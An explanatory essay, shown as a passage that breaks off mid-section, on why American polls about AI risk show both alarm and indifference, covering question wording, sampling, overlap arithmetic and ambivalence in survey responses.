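# Why polls show both alarm and indifference about AI risk

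## The conflicting polls and what could explain them

Annual polls since 2021 show that Americans have grown warier of artificial intelligence (AI). Pew Research Center (2026) asks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. In December 2022, 38% were more concerned than excited. That share reached 52% by the summer of 2023 and has stayed within two points of that level since. In June 2026, only 9% were more excited than concerned.

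The possibility that advanced AI could kill everyone dominated the news in September 2026. A researcher resigned from Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, and accused it of "gambling with our lives". Soon afterwards, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the top American AI companies to cooperate on slowing down (Landymore, 2026, *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*). In polls taken that month, Americans seem both frightened of AI and not much troubled by it.

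*The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a national poll of adults that Quinnipiac University published on 30 September. In it, 73% of respondents were very concerned (38%) or somewhat concerned (35%) that future AI systems could threaten human survival, while 25% were not so concerned (14%) or not concerned at all (11%). They were more evenly split about their day-to-day lives, where 53% expected AI to do more harm than good, 34% expected more good than harm and 13% gave no opinion. Yet when Gallup asks Americans to name the country's most important problem, almost nobody names technology.

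The split on daily life had hardly moved since Quinnipiac's previous AI poll in March, despite the alarm in September. When Quinnipiac asked which worried people more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents, programs that act on their own. Many of the 73% may therefore have been thinking of human misuse rather than AI turning against its makers.

Polls also find people who dismiss the risk. The London firm Public First interviewed 2,064 adults online for Politico on 13–15 September, and The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports the results. Of those adults, 17% called the risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity almost certain, 20% called it significant and 26% moderate, a total of 63%. Landymore adds that 22% saw a very small risk or none. About half of the respondents thought that AI leaders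 who warn that the technology could kill humanity genuinely believe their warnings, but 26% took the warnings, in the press report's wording, as "marketing to make AI products appear more powerful or important".

An earlier YouGov survey asked how concerned people were that "a technology will cause the end of the human race on Earth". Of those surveyed, 41% were very or somewhat concerned, and 45% were not very or not at all concerned. Neither this question nor Politico's uses the word "exaggerated", but both let respondents dismiss the fear. YouGov's question also didn't mention AI, and it was about whether a technology *will* end the human race, while Quinnipiac asked whether AI *could potentially threaten* its survival. The same person could consistently answer yes to Quinnipiac and tell YouGov they were not concerned.

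### What counts as a contradiction

Commentators tend to use the word "contradiction" for situations that have little in common. Strictly speaking, two answers contradict each other only if nobody could sincerely hold both at once. For example, if a respondent says that AI will probably wipe out humanity, and a minute later that it poses no serious danger, one of those answers must be a mistake, a guess or a reaction to the wording.

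Contradictory pairs of answers are rarer in the published polls than the headlines suggest. Someone who thinks company bosses exaggerate the danger to sell software can still rate the risk as moderate, because a self-interested warning can be true. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at one in twenty may find that alarming and still think talk of certain doom is overblown. In the September Quinnipiac poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, but people can distrust those leaders and still suspect that they mean what they say about danger.

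People can see both risk and benefit in AI without contradiction, as they can with cars or antibiotics. When pollsters offer a mixed answer, many people choose it. In a 2026 survey with Bentley University, Gallup (2026) found that 39% thought AI does more harm than good, while 52% thought it does equal amounts of each. In Pew's June survey, 37% felt equally concerned and excited. The two findings in the headline of YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) conflict less than the "but" between them implies. The same is true of the responses in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), which were optimistic on some topics and pessimistic on more.

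People can fear something without ranking it first. A homeowner on a fault line may expect an earthquake and still worry more about the mortgage. Belief in a risk differs from its salience, which is how much the issue is on a person's mind and affects what they do. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters conducted around the start of June. Of these voters, 27% thought it likely that AI would cause human extinction, and 6% put AI among their top two issues. The "don't care" in the title overstates this result, because a person can care a good deal about an issue that ranks third.

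### How pollsters arrive at a percentage

A poll's accuracy depends on how well its sample, the small group surveyed, resembles the larger population. Pollsters draw samples in several ways. Quinnipiac University (2026) describes the traditional method, random-digit dialling, in the notes to its May poll. Interviewers call randomly generated landline and mobile numbers. YouGov (2026) selects respondents from an opt-in panel, a pool of people who have signed up to answer surveys, so that together they resemble the country's adult citizens. Probability panels combine elements of both methods, as their organisers recruit members at random and then survey them online.

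Whatever the polling method, some groups answer more readily than others, and pollsters correct for this by weighting. Suppose women make up 51% of adults but only 40% of a sample. The pollster counts each woman's answer as 51/40, or about 1.28 answers, and each man's as 49/60, or about 0.82. In practice, pollsters weight for several traits at once. CBS News (2026) adjusted the sample for its May poll by gender, age, race, education and vote in the 2024 presidential election.

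The margin of error measures how far chance alone could throw a result off. If opinion splits evenly and the pollster draws n people at random, the percentage will land within about 98/√n points of the true figure in 95 samples out of 100. For the 2,064 people in the Politico poll, that is 2.2 points, the margin The Express Tribune gives. CBS News also interviewed 2,064 adults in May, but its margin is 2.7 points, probably because of weighting. When some answers count for more than others, the sample becomes less precise than its headcount implies, and pollsters call the size of this loss the design effect. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 1,320 adults from a probability panel at the University of Pennsylvania, has a design effect of 1.67. Its respondents therefore provide about as much information as 790 people drawn at random (1,320 divided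 by 1.67), and the margin grows from 2.7 to 3.5 points.

This margin covers only sampling error. Fox News notes in the methodology of one of its own polls that the wording and order of questions can also influence results. Two polls from 2026 differ by much more than sampling error would suggest. The Washington Times (2026) reports an NBC News survey of 1,000 registered voters, conducted from the end of February to the first days of March, in which 26% had a favourable view of AI and 46% a negative one. In July, HarrisX asked 2,011 registered voters a favourability question, and 56% were favourable and 36% unfavourable, according to *Most American voters have favorable view of AI* (Barrab, 2026). Chance might account for four points of difference between samples of this size, but the gap in favourable views is thirty. A sharp rise in enthusiasm between March and July also seems unlikely,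 because responses to Quinnipiac's harm-or-good question barely changed between March and September. One clue is that 28% of NBC's respondents were neither favourable nor negative, compared with 8% of HarrisX's.

With one exception, discussed below, every percentage so far is a topline, the overall share of respondents who gave a particular answer to one survey question. Newspapers print toplines, but these don't show the joint distribution, which is how the answers to two questions combine within the same people. That requires a cross-tabulation, which counts how many respondents gave each pair of answers. Pollsters routinely publish cross-tabulations by party, sex or age. For example, 70% of people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024, and 60% of those who voted for Donald Trump, see at least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity. But a table by party doesn't show whether the people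 who fear extinction are also the people who look forward to AI's benefits.

Jain's poll is the exception because Jain reports how the two answers overlap. In it, 27% of voters think extinction likely and 6% rank AI among their top two issues. Those figures alone would allow anything from zero to 6% to do both, but Jain also reports that 25% of all voters think extinction likely and do not rank AI among their top two issues. That leaves about 2% who do both. The other 4% or so, most of the voters who rank AI highly, do not think extinction likely and are presumably concerned about jobs or something else.

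### One pair of toplines, three different publics

Suppose a pollster reads two statements to 100 people and asks whether they agree with each. Fifty agree that AI threatens humanity, and fifty agree that fears about AI are overblown. At least three very different populations would produce these totals, depending on how much the two groups overlap.

| Which statements a person agrees with | Two camps | Ambivalent public | Random answers |
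|---|---|---|---|
| Only "AI threatens humanity" | 50 | 0 | 25 |
| Only "the fears are overblown" | 50 | 0 | 25 |
| Both | 0 | 50 | 25 |
| Neither | 0 | 50 | 25 |

In the two-camps column, the country is evenly split and each person's answers are consistent. In the next column, nobody takes a side. Half the people agree with both statements, and in this example they are ambivalent, meaning they hold both a positive and a negative evaluation of the same thing, each with some strength. The other half agree with neither statement. In the last column, people answer at random, as if tossing a coin for each statement. Social scientists call such a response a non-attitude, an answer from someone with no settled view on the question. With two coin tosses per person, about a quarter of the sample lands in each row.

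A newspaper that reported only "50% see a threat, 50% say overblown" would describe all three populations identically. A cross-tabulation of the two answers distinguishes them, and a single cell is enough because it determines the others. If x of every 100 people agree with both statements, then 50 − x agree only that AI threatens humanity, 50 − x agree only that the fears are overblown, and x agree with neither. The value of x is 0 for the two camps, 50 for the ambivalent public and about 25 for the coin-tossers.

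The method works only if the pollster asks about each statement separately. If the question had been "Which comes closer to your view: AI threatens humanity, or the fears are overblown?", nobody could have chosen both, and all three publics would have appeared split into two camps. Much of the published evidence comes from questions like this. Quinnipiac's question on daily life makes people choose between more harm and more good, and Politico's question on AI leaders makes them choose between sincerity and marketing. Ambivalent respondents have to pick a side or decline to answer.

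Even a proper cross-tabulation can't always distinguish firm opinions from random answers. The pattern of 25 in each row also appears when all 100 people hold firm opinions and the two opinions are unrelated, as a liking for jazz might be unrelated to a liking for dogs. Telling the two cases apart requires interviewing the same 100 people again a few months later. People with settled views will repeat their answers, barring a real change of mind, but if all 100 are answering at random, only about 25 will give the same pair of answers as before. The toplines will be roughly 50 and 50 both times, so opinion would look stable to a pollster who drew a fresh sample for the second round.

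Some surveys about AI are panel studies, which interview the same people more than once and link each person's answers. Of the 1,320 adults whom the Annenberg Public Policy Center interviewed in June and July 2026, 1,241 had also taken part in its previous survey in February and March. The topline report gives the results of both rounds, which show the net change on each question but not which people changed their answers. To find that out, an analyst would have to match each person's two questionnaires.

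### What two toplines guarantee

Toplines can sometimes show that some individuals must have agreed with both statements. If 60 of the 100 people in the example had instead agreed that AI threatens humanity, and 60 had agreed that the fears are overblown, at least 20 must have agreed with both. Only 40 people did not agree that AI is a threat, so even if all 40 called the fears overblown, the other 20 who did so must be people who see a threat.

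The general overlap rule is that if a% of respondents say one thing and b% say another, the share who say both is at least a + b − 100 percent, or zero if that is negative, and at most the smaller of a% and b%. If both figures are 60%, the overlap is between 20% and 60%. If both are 50%, it is between 0% and 50%, which is why the three publics in the table could produce the same toplines.

The rule works only if both percentages describe the same people, and it gives a minimum, not an estimate. In the Quinnipiac poll, 73% were concerned about human survival and 34% expected more good than harm in their daily lives. Since 73 + 34 − 100 = 7, at least 7% of the sample held both views, which don't contradict each other. If the September poll had about the same margin of error as Quinnipiac's May poll, 3.4 points, and both percentages were too high by that much, the minimum for the whole country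 would be almost zero.

A University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) survey of 2,519 adults in October 2025 found that 69.5% expected AI to have harmful unintended outcomes and 51.7% expected valuable ones. If everyone answered both questions, between 21% and 51.7% expected both. The overall percentages don't show whether these people felt torn or simply thought AI would have both effects.

The rule doesn't guarantee any overlap between the two most directly conflicting views. In Politico's poll, 63% saw at least a moderate risk and 26% called the warnings marketing. These add up to 89%, so it is possible that no respondent gave both answers. In Jain's poll, 27% thought extinction likely and 94% did not rank AI among their top two issues, so at least 21% must have fallen into both groups. The actual overlap was 25%, above that minimum and close to the maximum of 27%.

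### Four candidate explanations

Four explanations could account for polls in which alarm and indifference appear side by side.

1. The questions produce the conflict. Pollsters ask about different things in different words, and respondents without a settled view react to the words in front of them.
2. The same people hold both views. Each of them has real reasons for fear and real reasons for calm or hope, and a question brings out whichever side it touches.
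3. Different people hold the two views. An alarmed public and an unworried public live in one country, and every national percentage mixes them together.
4. People believe in the danger but give it low priority. They can sincerely think that AI might end humanity while they judge parties and governments on matters that press on them sooner.

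## First explanation: the questions produce the conflict

Poll answers depend on the question as well as on the person. If most people have only loose opinions about AI, they will express alarm when asked about human extinction and approval when asked about useful products. The two results will seem to conflict even if nobody has changed their mind. Since the 1940s, researchers have studied how questions shape answers, and most of the case for this explanation rests on their work.

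### How a person arrives at an answer

In *The Psychology of Survey Response* (2000), Roger Tourangeau, Lance Rips and Kenneth Rasinski divide answering a survey question into four steps. The respondent understands the question, recalls relevant information, forms a judgement from what comes to mind, and fits that judgement to one of the answers offered. A difference at any step can lead two people with the same views to give different answers.

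The conflict can first arise from how people understand a question. In a 2023 YouGov poll, 46% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that AI might end the human race. The research organisation Rethink Priorities (2023) pointed out that respondents could have read "concerned" in several ways. Some may have thought about how likely the outcome was, others about how bad it would be, and others about how anxious they felt. When Rethink Priorities surveyed 2,444 American adults online that April and asked how much they worried in daily life about AI's negative effects, 72% answered only a little or not at all. The same person could truthfully report concern in the YouGov poll and little daily worry in the Rethink Priorities survey.

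John Zaller and Stanley Feldman concentrated on recall and judgement in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response* (1992). They call any reason that might tip a person towards one side of an issue a "consideration". They argue that most people have considerations on both sides of most issues, and answer a question by averaging over those that happen to be in mind. Which ones come to mind is partly chance, but people are more likely to recall something they have thought about recently, including something the interviewer has just mentioned. On this account, most respondents have no finished opinion to report, and form one on the spot from reasons they really hold.

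Suppose someone has ten considerations about AI, six worrying and four hopeful, and answers a poll by recalling three at random and going with the majority. They will give a worried answer 67% of the time. If the question mentions one of the worries, so that it is certain to be among the three, the chance of a worried answer rises to 83%. If the question mentions one of the hopes instead, the chance falls to 42%. A pollster surveying a country of such people would find a large worried majority or a hopeful one, depending on the wording, even though everyone had the same ten considerations.

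Philip Converse had given a bleaker account in *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964). Interviewers had asked the same Americans the same policy questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960, and on some issues many people switched sides seemingly at random. Converse concluded that much of the public had no opinion on those issues and answered anyway. These answers are non-attitudes, like those of the coin-tossing public in the earlier example. George Bishop and colleagues showed in 1980 how easily pollsters collect them, when about a third of their respondents gave an opinion on a "Public Affairs Act" that did not exist.

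How many answers about AI are non-attitudes probably depends on how specific the question is. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew report on 5,119 adults surveyed in February, found that 96% know at least a little about AI and about half have heard a lot, up from 26% in 2022. These people have something to draw on when a pollster asks about AI in general, but perhaps not when the question is about a draft law they have never heard of.

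Some respondents also make little effort. Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed 2,000 Americans in 2018 for *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (2019). One question asked people to tick which of ten applications use a given technology. A regression in the report's *Appendix C* implies that people who finished the survey five minutes faster than the 13-minute median ticked about 1.4 fewer items. Taking longer than the median made no difference.

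### What people take "AI" to mean

The word "AI" covers chatbots, cancer screening, drones and fictional robots, and pollsters seldom specify which they mean, so respondents supply their own meaning. Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025), in *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, reviewed the field using a database of about 1,800 questions from 218 studies and found that most of the questions concerned AI in general. In Pew Research Center's *What do Americans think AI is?* (2026), 29% of respondents named chatbots as the first kind of AI that came to mind, 8% named robots or science fiction, including *The Terminator*, and 7% named images and videos. Other answers varied widely and included search engines and computers.

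Zhang and Dafoe tested the effect of the name with a split-ballot experiment, a survey that randomly gives respondents different versions of a question, so that any difference beyond chance comes from the wording. Each respondent saw one of four terms ("AI", "automation", "machine learning" or "robotics") and ticked the applications, from the list of ten, that they thought used that technology. The share of ticks varied with the term by more than chance would explain for every application except social robots. The term mattered most for industrial robots, where it accounted for roughly 8% of the variation in answers, and for Google Search, where the figure was about 5%. For driverless cars it was nearer 1%.

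A different name can therefore change what people picture, but it doesn't always change their judgement. In a second experiment in the same survey, Zhang and Dafoe asked people whether "AI", "AI and robots" or "robots", chosen at random, should be carefully managed. On a scale from −2 (total disagreement) to 2 (total agreement), the averages were 1.49, 1.46 and 1.40, and differences that small could be chance. The power of the technology seems to matter more than its label. The same respondents supported AI more than they supported high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines better than a typical person at almost all economically important tasks. The gap was 0.24 points on a five-point scale, small but well outside the margin of error of 0.04.

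Two polls from early 2023 suggest that the way a question describes AI can affect answers more than the name it uses. Monmouth University described AI to respondents as "computers that can think for themselves" and found that 9% expected more good than harm from it, 41% more harm than good and 46% equal amounts. Rethink Priorities left that phrase out and found that 48% expected more good, 31% more harm and 19% an even balance. It suspected that the phrase made people think of hostile machines, but the two polls also differed in their samples, dates and answer options, so the phrase may explain only part of the gap.

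A recent experiment makes the suspicion less likely to be correct. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned Americans to read seven or eight pages about AI, written either in humanlike terms (models that "think" and "make decisions") or in plain technical ones. Participants answered questions before and after reading, about topics such as loss of human control and AI's overall effect on society. Among the 718 people in these groups who passed a reading test, the humanlike language made little or no difference. If several pages of it barely change views, if at all, one clause in a poll question probably cannot account for a 39-point gap, although reading a passage and answering a question are different tasks.

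### The answers on offer

People also tend to agree with whatever statement an interviewer reads out, which survey researchers call acquiescence. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser showed this in the 1970s by asking a random half of a sample whether they agreed that individuals are more to blame than social conditions for crime, and the other half whether they agreed that social conditions are more to blame than individuals. About 60% agreed with the first statement and 57% with the second. Since the halves were random, both represent the same public, and by the overlap rule at least 17% of that public would agree with both statements.

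Many questions about AI have this format. Ipsos, a market research company, asks whether people agree that products and services using AI have more benefits than drawbacks. Rethink Priorities (2023) tested whether the format affected answers about extinction risk. In June 2023 it showed 2,407 American adults a statement from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Everyone rated the statement twice, in random order, once on a scale from disagreement to agreement and once on a scale from opposition to support. On the first scale, 59% agreed and 26% disagreed. On the second, 58% supported the statement and 22% opposed it.

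The near-match is less reassuring than it looks because respondents had a reason to keep their second rating consistent with their first. Both ratings were also of the same statement, so a person inclined to say yes would have done so both times. A better test would show a random half of the sample the opposite statement, that extinction risk from AI should not be a global priority, and compare the share who reject it with the 59% who accepted the original.

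Offering a middle option also changes the results. When Britain's Office for National Statistics asked about AI's risks and benefits, 28% saw more risks, 14% saw more benefits and 43% saw equal amounts. Dreksler and colleagues warn against quoting only the first two figures, which would make the public look twice as likely to be pessimistic as optimistic and leave out the largest group. Mixed views are also common when people answer in their own words. *Americans on AI, In Their Own Words*, the polling firm Slingshot Strategies' account of its own method, labels the largest group of Americans, 33%, "concerned but mixed".

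Offering a middle option can also change the balance between the two sides. In Quinnipiac's September poll, which offered only more harm or more good, harm led by about 1.6 to 1. Gallup also offers equal amounts of harm and good, and there harm led by more than four to one. If the middle option had drawn proportionally from both sides, the ratio would have stayed the same. It seems to have drawn mostly from the hopeful, perhaps because many people who choose "more good" when they have to pick a side are only slightly persuaded. Some of the difference may come from the subject, since Quinnipiac asked about people's daily lives and Gallup did not.

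### What comes before the question, and inside it

The classic example of a question-order effect comes from 1948, when American pollsters asked whether the United States should let communist reporters in to send back the news as they saw it. About 37% said yes when this question came first. When it followed a question about whether the Soviet Union should admit American reporters, 73% said yes, because the earlier question had made people think about fairness.

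Question order could affect surveys on AI in the same way. In its February survey, Pew Research Center (2026) asked everyone to name the first kind of AI that came to mind, then to say how often they interact with AI, then to judge its impact on society over the next 20 years, and then its impact on themselves. Someone who has just typed "ChatGPT" may judge AI's effect on society with ChatGPT in mind, and someone who has just thought about society may answer the question about their own life in the same mood. Pew randomised the order of two later questions, on confidence in the government and in companies, and recorded the order each person saw. The published totals combine the two orders, which balances out any effect but also hides its size.

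Hou and colleagues had a fifth group, 97 people after exclusions, read excerpts from three articles that warned of severe dangers from AI, one of which compared its power with that of nuclear weapons. This group's views shifted substantially, unlike those of the people who read neutral explanations. The excerpts are a much stronger prompt than an earlier survey question, but the result fits Zaller and Feldman's theory that considerations about AI's dangers, once fresh in people's minds, influence their next answers.

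Pollsters can also put the considerations into the question itself. In March 2023 a group of technology leaders signed an open letter calling for a pause on training the most powerful AI systems, and YouGov asked about such a pause in three versions. One mentioned that more than a thousand technology leaders had signed, and one added a short statement of opposition. The changes made almost no difference, with support between 58% and 61% and opposition between 19% and 23%. Rethink Priorities then asked a version that described the signers as only "some" leaders and included the view of other leaders who disagreed. It found 51% in support and 25% opposed. AI Impacts, a research group that collects AI surveys, also lists a question by the AI Policy Institute, which it describes as a pro-caution advocacy organisation. That question asked about "a legally enforced pause on advanced artificial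 intelligence research" and drew 49% support and 25% opposition.

The same institute was on one side of the clearest case of conflicting polls. In 2024 California's legislature debated Senate Bill 1047, which would have required the developers of the most expensive AI models to test whether those models could cause catastrophic harm. The AI Policy Institute polled Californians on the bill three times that summer. In the last poll, in late August, it told respondents that the bill would require companies that develop advanced AI to run safety tests, and would hold developers liable for catastrophic harm caused by their models if they had not taken appropriate precautions. In that poll, 70% of respondents supported the bill and 13% opposed it.

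The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, commissioned its own poll and described the bill quite differently. It told respondents that the law would create a new state agency to determine how companies can develop AI models, and that small startups might have to pay tens of millions of dollars in fines if they didn't carry out the orders of state bureaucrats. It added that some people said such rules would drive companies and jobs out of California. In this poll, 28% supported the proposal and 46% opposed it.

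The 42-point gap in support is far beyond sampling error. Few respondents can have known much about the bill, so most had to rely on the description they had just read, and each description gave only one side's considerations. The Chamber's description was also factually doubtful, because the bill applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train, which excludes most small startups. Most Californians probably had no opinion of Senate Bill 1047, so neither poll shows what they thought of it. The polls do show that people like safety tests and liability for disasters, and dislike bureaucrats and lost jobs. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

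### Scales for very small chances

People's estimates of extinction risk can also depend heavily on how they are asked for a number. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public for the chance that humanity goes extinct by 2100 from any cause. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), an essay on wording effects in the institute's work, reports that the median was 5% when respondents answered with a percentage. When they answered in the form "1 in X", with the odds of events such as a lightning strike for comparison, the median was about 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times smaller.

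People who think in whole percentages have few ways to express a chance below 1%, and 5% already feels low to them. The list of rare events has the opposite effect, since it suggests that one in several million is a normal answer. Neither median reliably shows what the public believes. Most respondents have presumably never put a number on human extinction before, so they relied on the scale to choose one.

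For AI in particular, Rethink Priorities asked people in June 2023 for the percentage chance that it would cause human extinction by 2100. The average was 26%, the median 15% and the most common answer about 1%, so a reporter could have written three very different headlines from one question. In April, Rethink Priorities had used a verbal scale, and 66% chose "not at all likely", whereas in June it estimated that only 13% would give a chance of exactly zero. Part of that difference must come from the June question covering a longer period.

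The time horizon alone can change the figures a lot. In YouGov's poll that spring, which set no time limit, 44% thought it very or somewhat likely that AI would cause human extinction. Rethink Priorities asked about specific periods, and found that 22% thought extinction at least moderately likely within 50 years and 9% within ten. A respondent who says yes to YouGov and no to Rethink Priorities may expect extinction to come after the period in the question.

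### Ipsos against Pew

A widely noticed pair of 2025 polls shows several of these effects. Ipsos found Americans almost evenly split over whether AI products and services have more benefits than drawbacks, with 42% saying they do and 41% saying they don't. In Pew's poll, 50% were more concerned than excited about the increased use of AI in daily life and 10% were more excited than concerned, while most of the rest chose the mixed answer. An editor could use the Ipsos poll to report that the country is evenly divided, or the Pew poll to report that it is worried.

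The two questions differ in three ways. Ipsos asked about products and services, which people mostly choose to use, while Pew asked about the spread of AI through daily life, which people may feel is happening to them. Ipsos gave people a favourable statement to accept or reject, while Pew offered three answers. Most importantly, Ipsos asked for a judgement and Pew asked for a feeling. Someone can find a chatbot useful on balance and still feel uneasy that it is turning up everywhere. In the surveys that Dreksler and colleagues analysed, 88% of questions concerned what people think or know about AI, and only 4% concerned emotions.

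In *What Do People Really Think About AI?*, a newsletter article, Second Raven reports putting the Ipsos statement to a census-matched sample of 500 American adults on 30 October 2025. An AI program then interviewed them about what they had been picturing. Half agreed that AI has more benefits than drawbacks, and 20% disagreed. Most had thought of chatbots such as ChatGPT, and others of virtual assistants, fitness trackers or medical tools.

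Whether they had thought about individuals or society mattered more. About 64% had considered only the effects on individuals, such as time saved at work, and of these 62% agreed with the statement and 10% disagreed. The other 36% had considered at least some effects on society. They mentioned job losses most often, then privacy and surveillance, and some mentioned election manipulation or the concentration of AI's gains in a few large companies. In this group, 31% agreed and 39% disagreed.

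Second Raven concludes that the answer depended "entirely" on what the respondent was thinking about. Its design cannot support that, because the study let respondents choose whether to think about themselves or about society. Those who already disliked AI may have been more likely to bring up jobs and surveillance, either while answering or afterwards, when the interviewer asked for reasons. The gap between the groups is real, but it combines the effect of what people were thinking about with the opinions they already held.

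Pew's February 2026 survey gives a rough idea of how much a frame set by the pollster affects answers. In it, 40% of adults expected AI's impact on society over 20 years to be negative and 16% expected it to be positive (Pew Research Center, 2026). For the impact on themselves, the split was 31% to 23%. Negative answers therefore led by 24 points for society and 8 points for the self, a difference of 16 points. In Second Raven's study, the groups that chose different frames for themselves were 60 points apart, from a favourable lead of 52 to an unfavourable lead of 8. The questions are not identical, and Pew respondents' answers to one may have influenced their answers to the other. But if the frame alone had as large an effect as Second Raven's study suggests, Pew's gap should have been much larger.

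Second Raven's numbers also don't reproduce the Ipsos result they were meant to explain. Disagreement was 39% among people thinking about society and 10% in the other group, so no mixture of the two could reach the 41% that Ipsos found. The wording was the same in both polls, so the remaining possible explanations for the difference are the sample, the date, the exact answer options and the question's place in the survey. To measure the frame's effect properly, a pollster would have to randomly assign half of a sample to a question about their own lives and the other half to one about the country.

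### What wording cannot explain

Polls with nearly the same wording sometimes disagree widely. In January 2023 Monmouth asked whether a federal agency should regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines, and 55% were in favour and 41% opposed. Three months later Rethink Priorities asked a very similar question and found 70% in favour and 21% opposed. Such a small difference in wording can hardly explain the 15-point gap in support, so differences in how or when pollsters recruit respondents can be enough to make polls disagree.

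Changes over time are harder for this explanation to account for, because wording can't make the answers to an unchanged question shift. On Pew's question, the share more concerned than excited rose by 14 points between December 2022 and the summer of 2023. Pew had changed the wording just before that, but the result barely moved. The 2021 version began by saying that AI programs learn tasks humans typically do, and 37% were more concerned than excited, against 38% in 2022 without that introduction. Pew also found that the share expecting AI to reduce the number of jobs in the country rose from 64% in 2024 to 71% in 2026. Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* reports a similar shift in the Bentley–Gallup series, where the share who think AI does more harm than good rose from 31% to nearly 40% in a year.

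A defender of the first explanation can reply that people came to understand the same words differently. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, and someone who pictured robots when answering Pew that December may have pictured a chatbot by the next summer. Pew did not ask what people think of as AI until 2026, so nobody can check this against earlier answers. The reply is plausible, but a defender who makes it gives up part of the original claim. If people now picture something different when they hear "AI" because they have used it or read about it, then their opinions have changed in an ordinary way.

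The reply doesn't work at all for opposite shifts in opinion. Gottfried and colleagues report that between 2024 and 2026, on the same question, the share of Republicans with little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively fell from 70% to 61%, while among Democrats it rose by 20 points to 74%. The obvious reason for both shifts is that a Republican president replaced a Democratic one in between, and people with no view of the matter would not have reacted to that change so consistently along party lines.

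Some majorities also appear whatever the wording. When Pew asks about AI's effect on jobs over the next 20 years, 71% expect fewer jobs and 5% expect more. When Bentley and Gallup ask about the next decade, the figures are nearly 80% and 6%. In March, seven in ten respondents to a Quinnipiac University poll thought AI would cut jobs. In 2018, Zhang and Dafoe tested the effect of the time frame by randomly giving people a horizon of 10, 20 or 50 years, or none. It made no detectable difference to whether people expected AI to create or destroy more jobs. About two-thirds of Gottfried and colleagues' respondents thought AI was advancing too quickly, and 2% thought it was advancing too slowly. Support for a pause was at least about double opposition in the 2023 versions described above, though it fell short of a majority in one of them.

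The Chamber of Commerce's poll shows that a sufficiently loaded question can overturn such a lead, at least on a bill that few people know. Overall verdicts on AI are more fragile. Small changes in what a question asks about or the answers it offers seem enough to reverse whether the public expects more harm or more good from AI, as in the 2023 Monmouth and Rethink Priorities polls. Even so, YouGov (2026) found in February that 58% of Americans trusted AI not much or not at all, while 35% trusted it more than that, so answers about trust lean the same way as answers to Pew's question about feelings.

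The lopsided results also limit how many people can be answering at random. Pew's question on pace has four possible answers, counting "not sure", so about a quarter of the people who picked blindly would choose "too slowly". Only 2% of all respondents chose it, so at most about 8% can have been picking blindly. The same calculation gives at most 20% for Pew's jobs question, where 5% chose "more jobs". These limits are loose, because people with no opinion may prefer "not sure" or whichever answer sounds safe, and the calculation would then miss them. Converse's non-attitudes may therefore account for much of the polling on Senate Bill 1047, but for only a small part of the polling on jobs or the speed of AI. The evidence on AI in general better fits Zaller and Feldman's respondents, who have real reasons on both sides and answer from whichever come to mind.

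## Second explanation: the same people hold both views

If most people have real reasons on both sides, the polls may conflict because the same people hold both views. A teacher who plans lessons with a chatbot every evening may also dread what its makers will build next. She will sincerely express hope in a poll about useful products and alarm in a poll about human survival.

In both this explanation and the previous one, the question determines which view a person expresses. The two differ in what they predict if a pollster asks about both the good and the bad in one interview. People who form opinions on the spot should have little to report beyond what the question has just mentioned, whereas people who hold both views should report both a hope and a fear, each with some strength. Testing this requires surveys that ask about the good and the bad separately, and researchers have now asked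 people in several countries such questions about AI.

### Ambivalence and its lookalikes

Ambivalent people have fairly strong feelings both for and against the same thing. In a poll, they are easy to confuse with people who are indifferent, moderate or uncertain. Indifferent people have hardly any feelings about AI. Moderates have mild feelings in both directions and are comfortable with them. Uncertain people don't know enough to judge, and new information could settle the matter for them.

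The confusion arises because most polls place people on a single scale from "good" to "bad". A poll could instead let people rate their positive and negative feelings about AI separately, from 0 (none) to 4 (very strong).

| State of mind | Positive feeling | Negative feeling | Answer on a good–bad scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambivalent | 4 | 4 | Middle |
| Moderate | 2 | 2 | Middle |
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | Middle |
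| Uncertain | Can't say | Can't say | Middle, or no answer |

A good–bad scale records only the balance between the two feelings, and here the balance is always zero. *Let's not be indifferent about robots* (Stapels and Eyssel, 2021) demonstrated the problem by asking 45 people at a German university, nearly all students, to rate robots and staplers from 1 (negative) to 9 (positive). Robots averaged 5.89 and staplers 5.80, so on that scale alone, participants seemed to feel about the same about both.

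Other questions in the same experiment showed that the students felt differently about the two. When asked how conflicted, indecisive and mixed their feelings were, again from 1 to 9, they averaged 5.70 for robots and 2.99 for staplers. They also found robots much more exciting. The researchers had picked the two words because an earlier group of students rated them alike, so the matching averages on the good–bad scale were expected. The experiment shows that such a scale can hide ambivalence, but 45 students can't show how common ambivalence about robots is.

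Large surveys still rely on a single scale from good to bad. Flanders and Nungsari (2026), in *Conditional Values*, analysed answers from 40,960 people in 24 countries to a World Values Survey question on whether AI is good or bad for humanity. They note that people can see both benefits and threats in AI, but a question of this kind can't show how many do.

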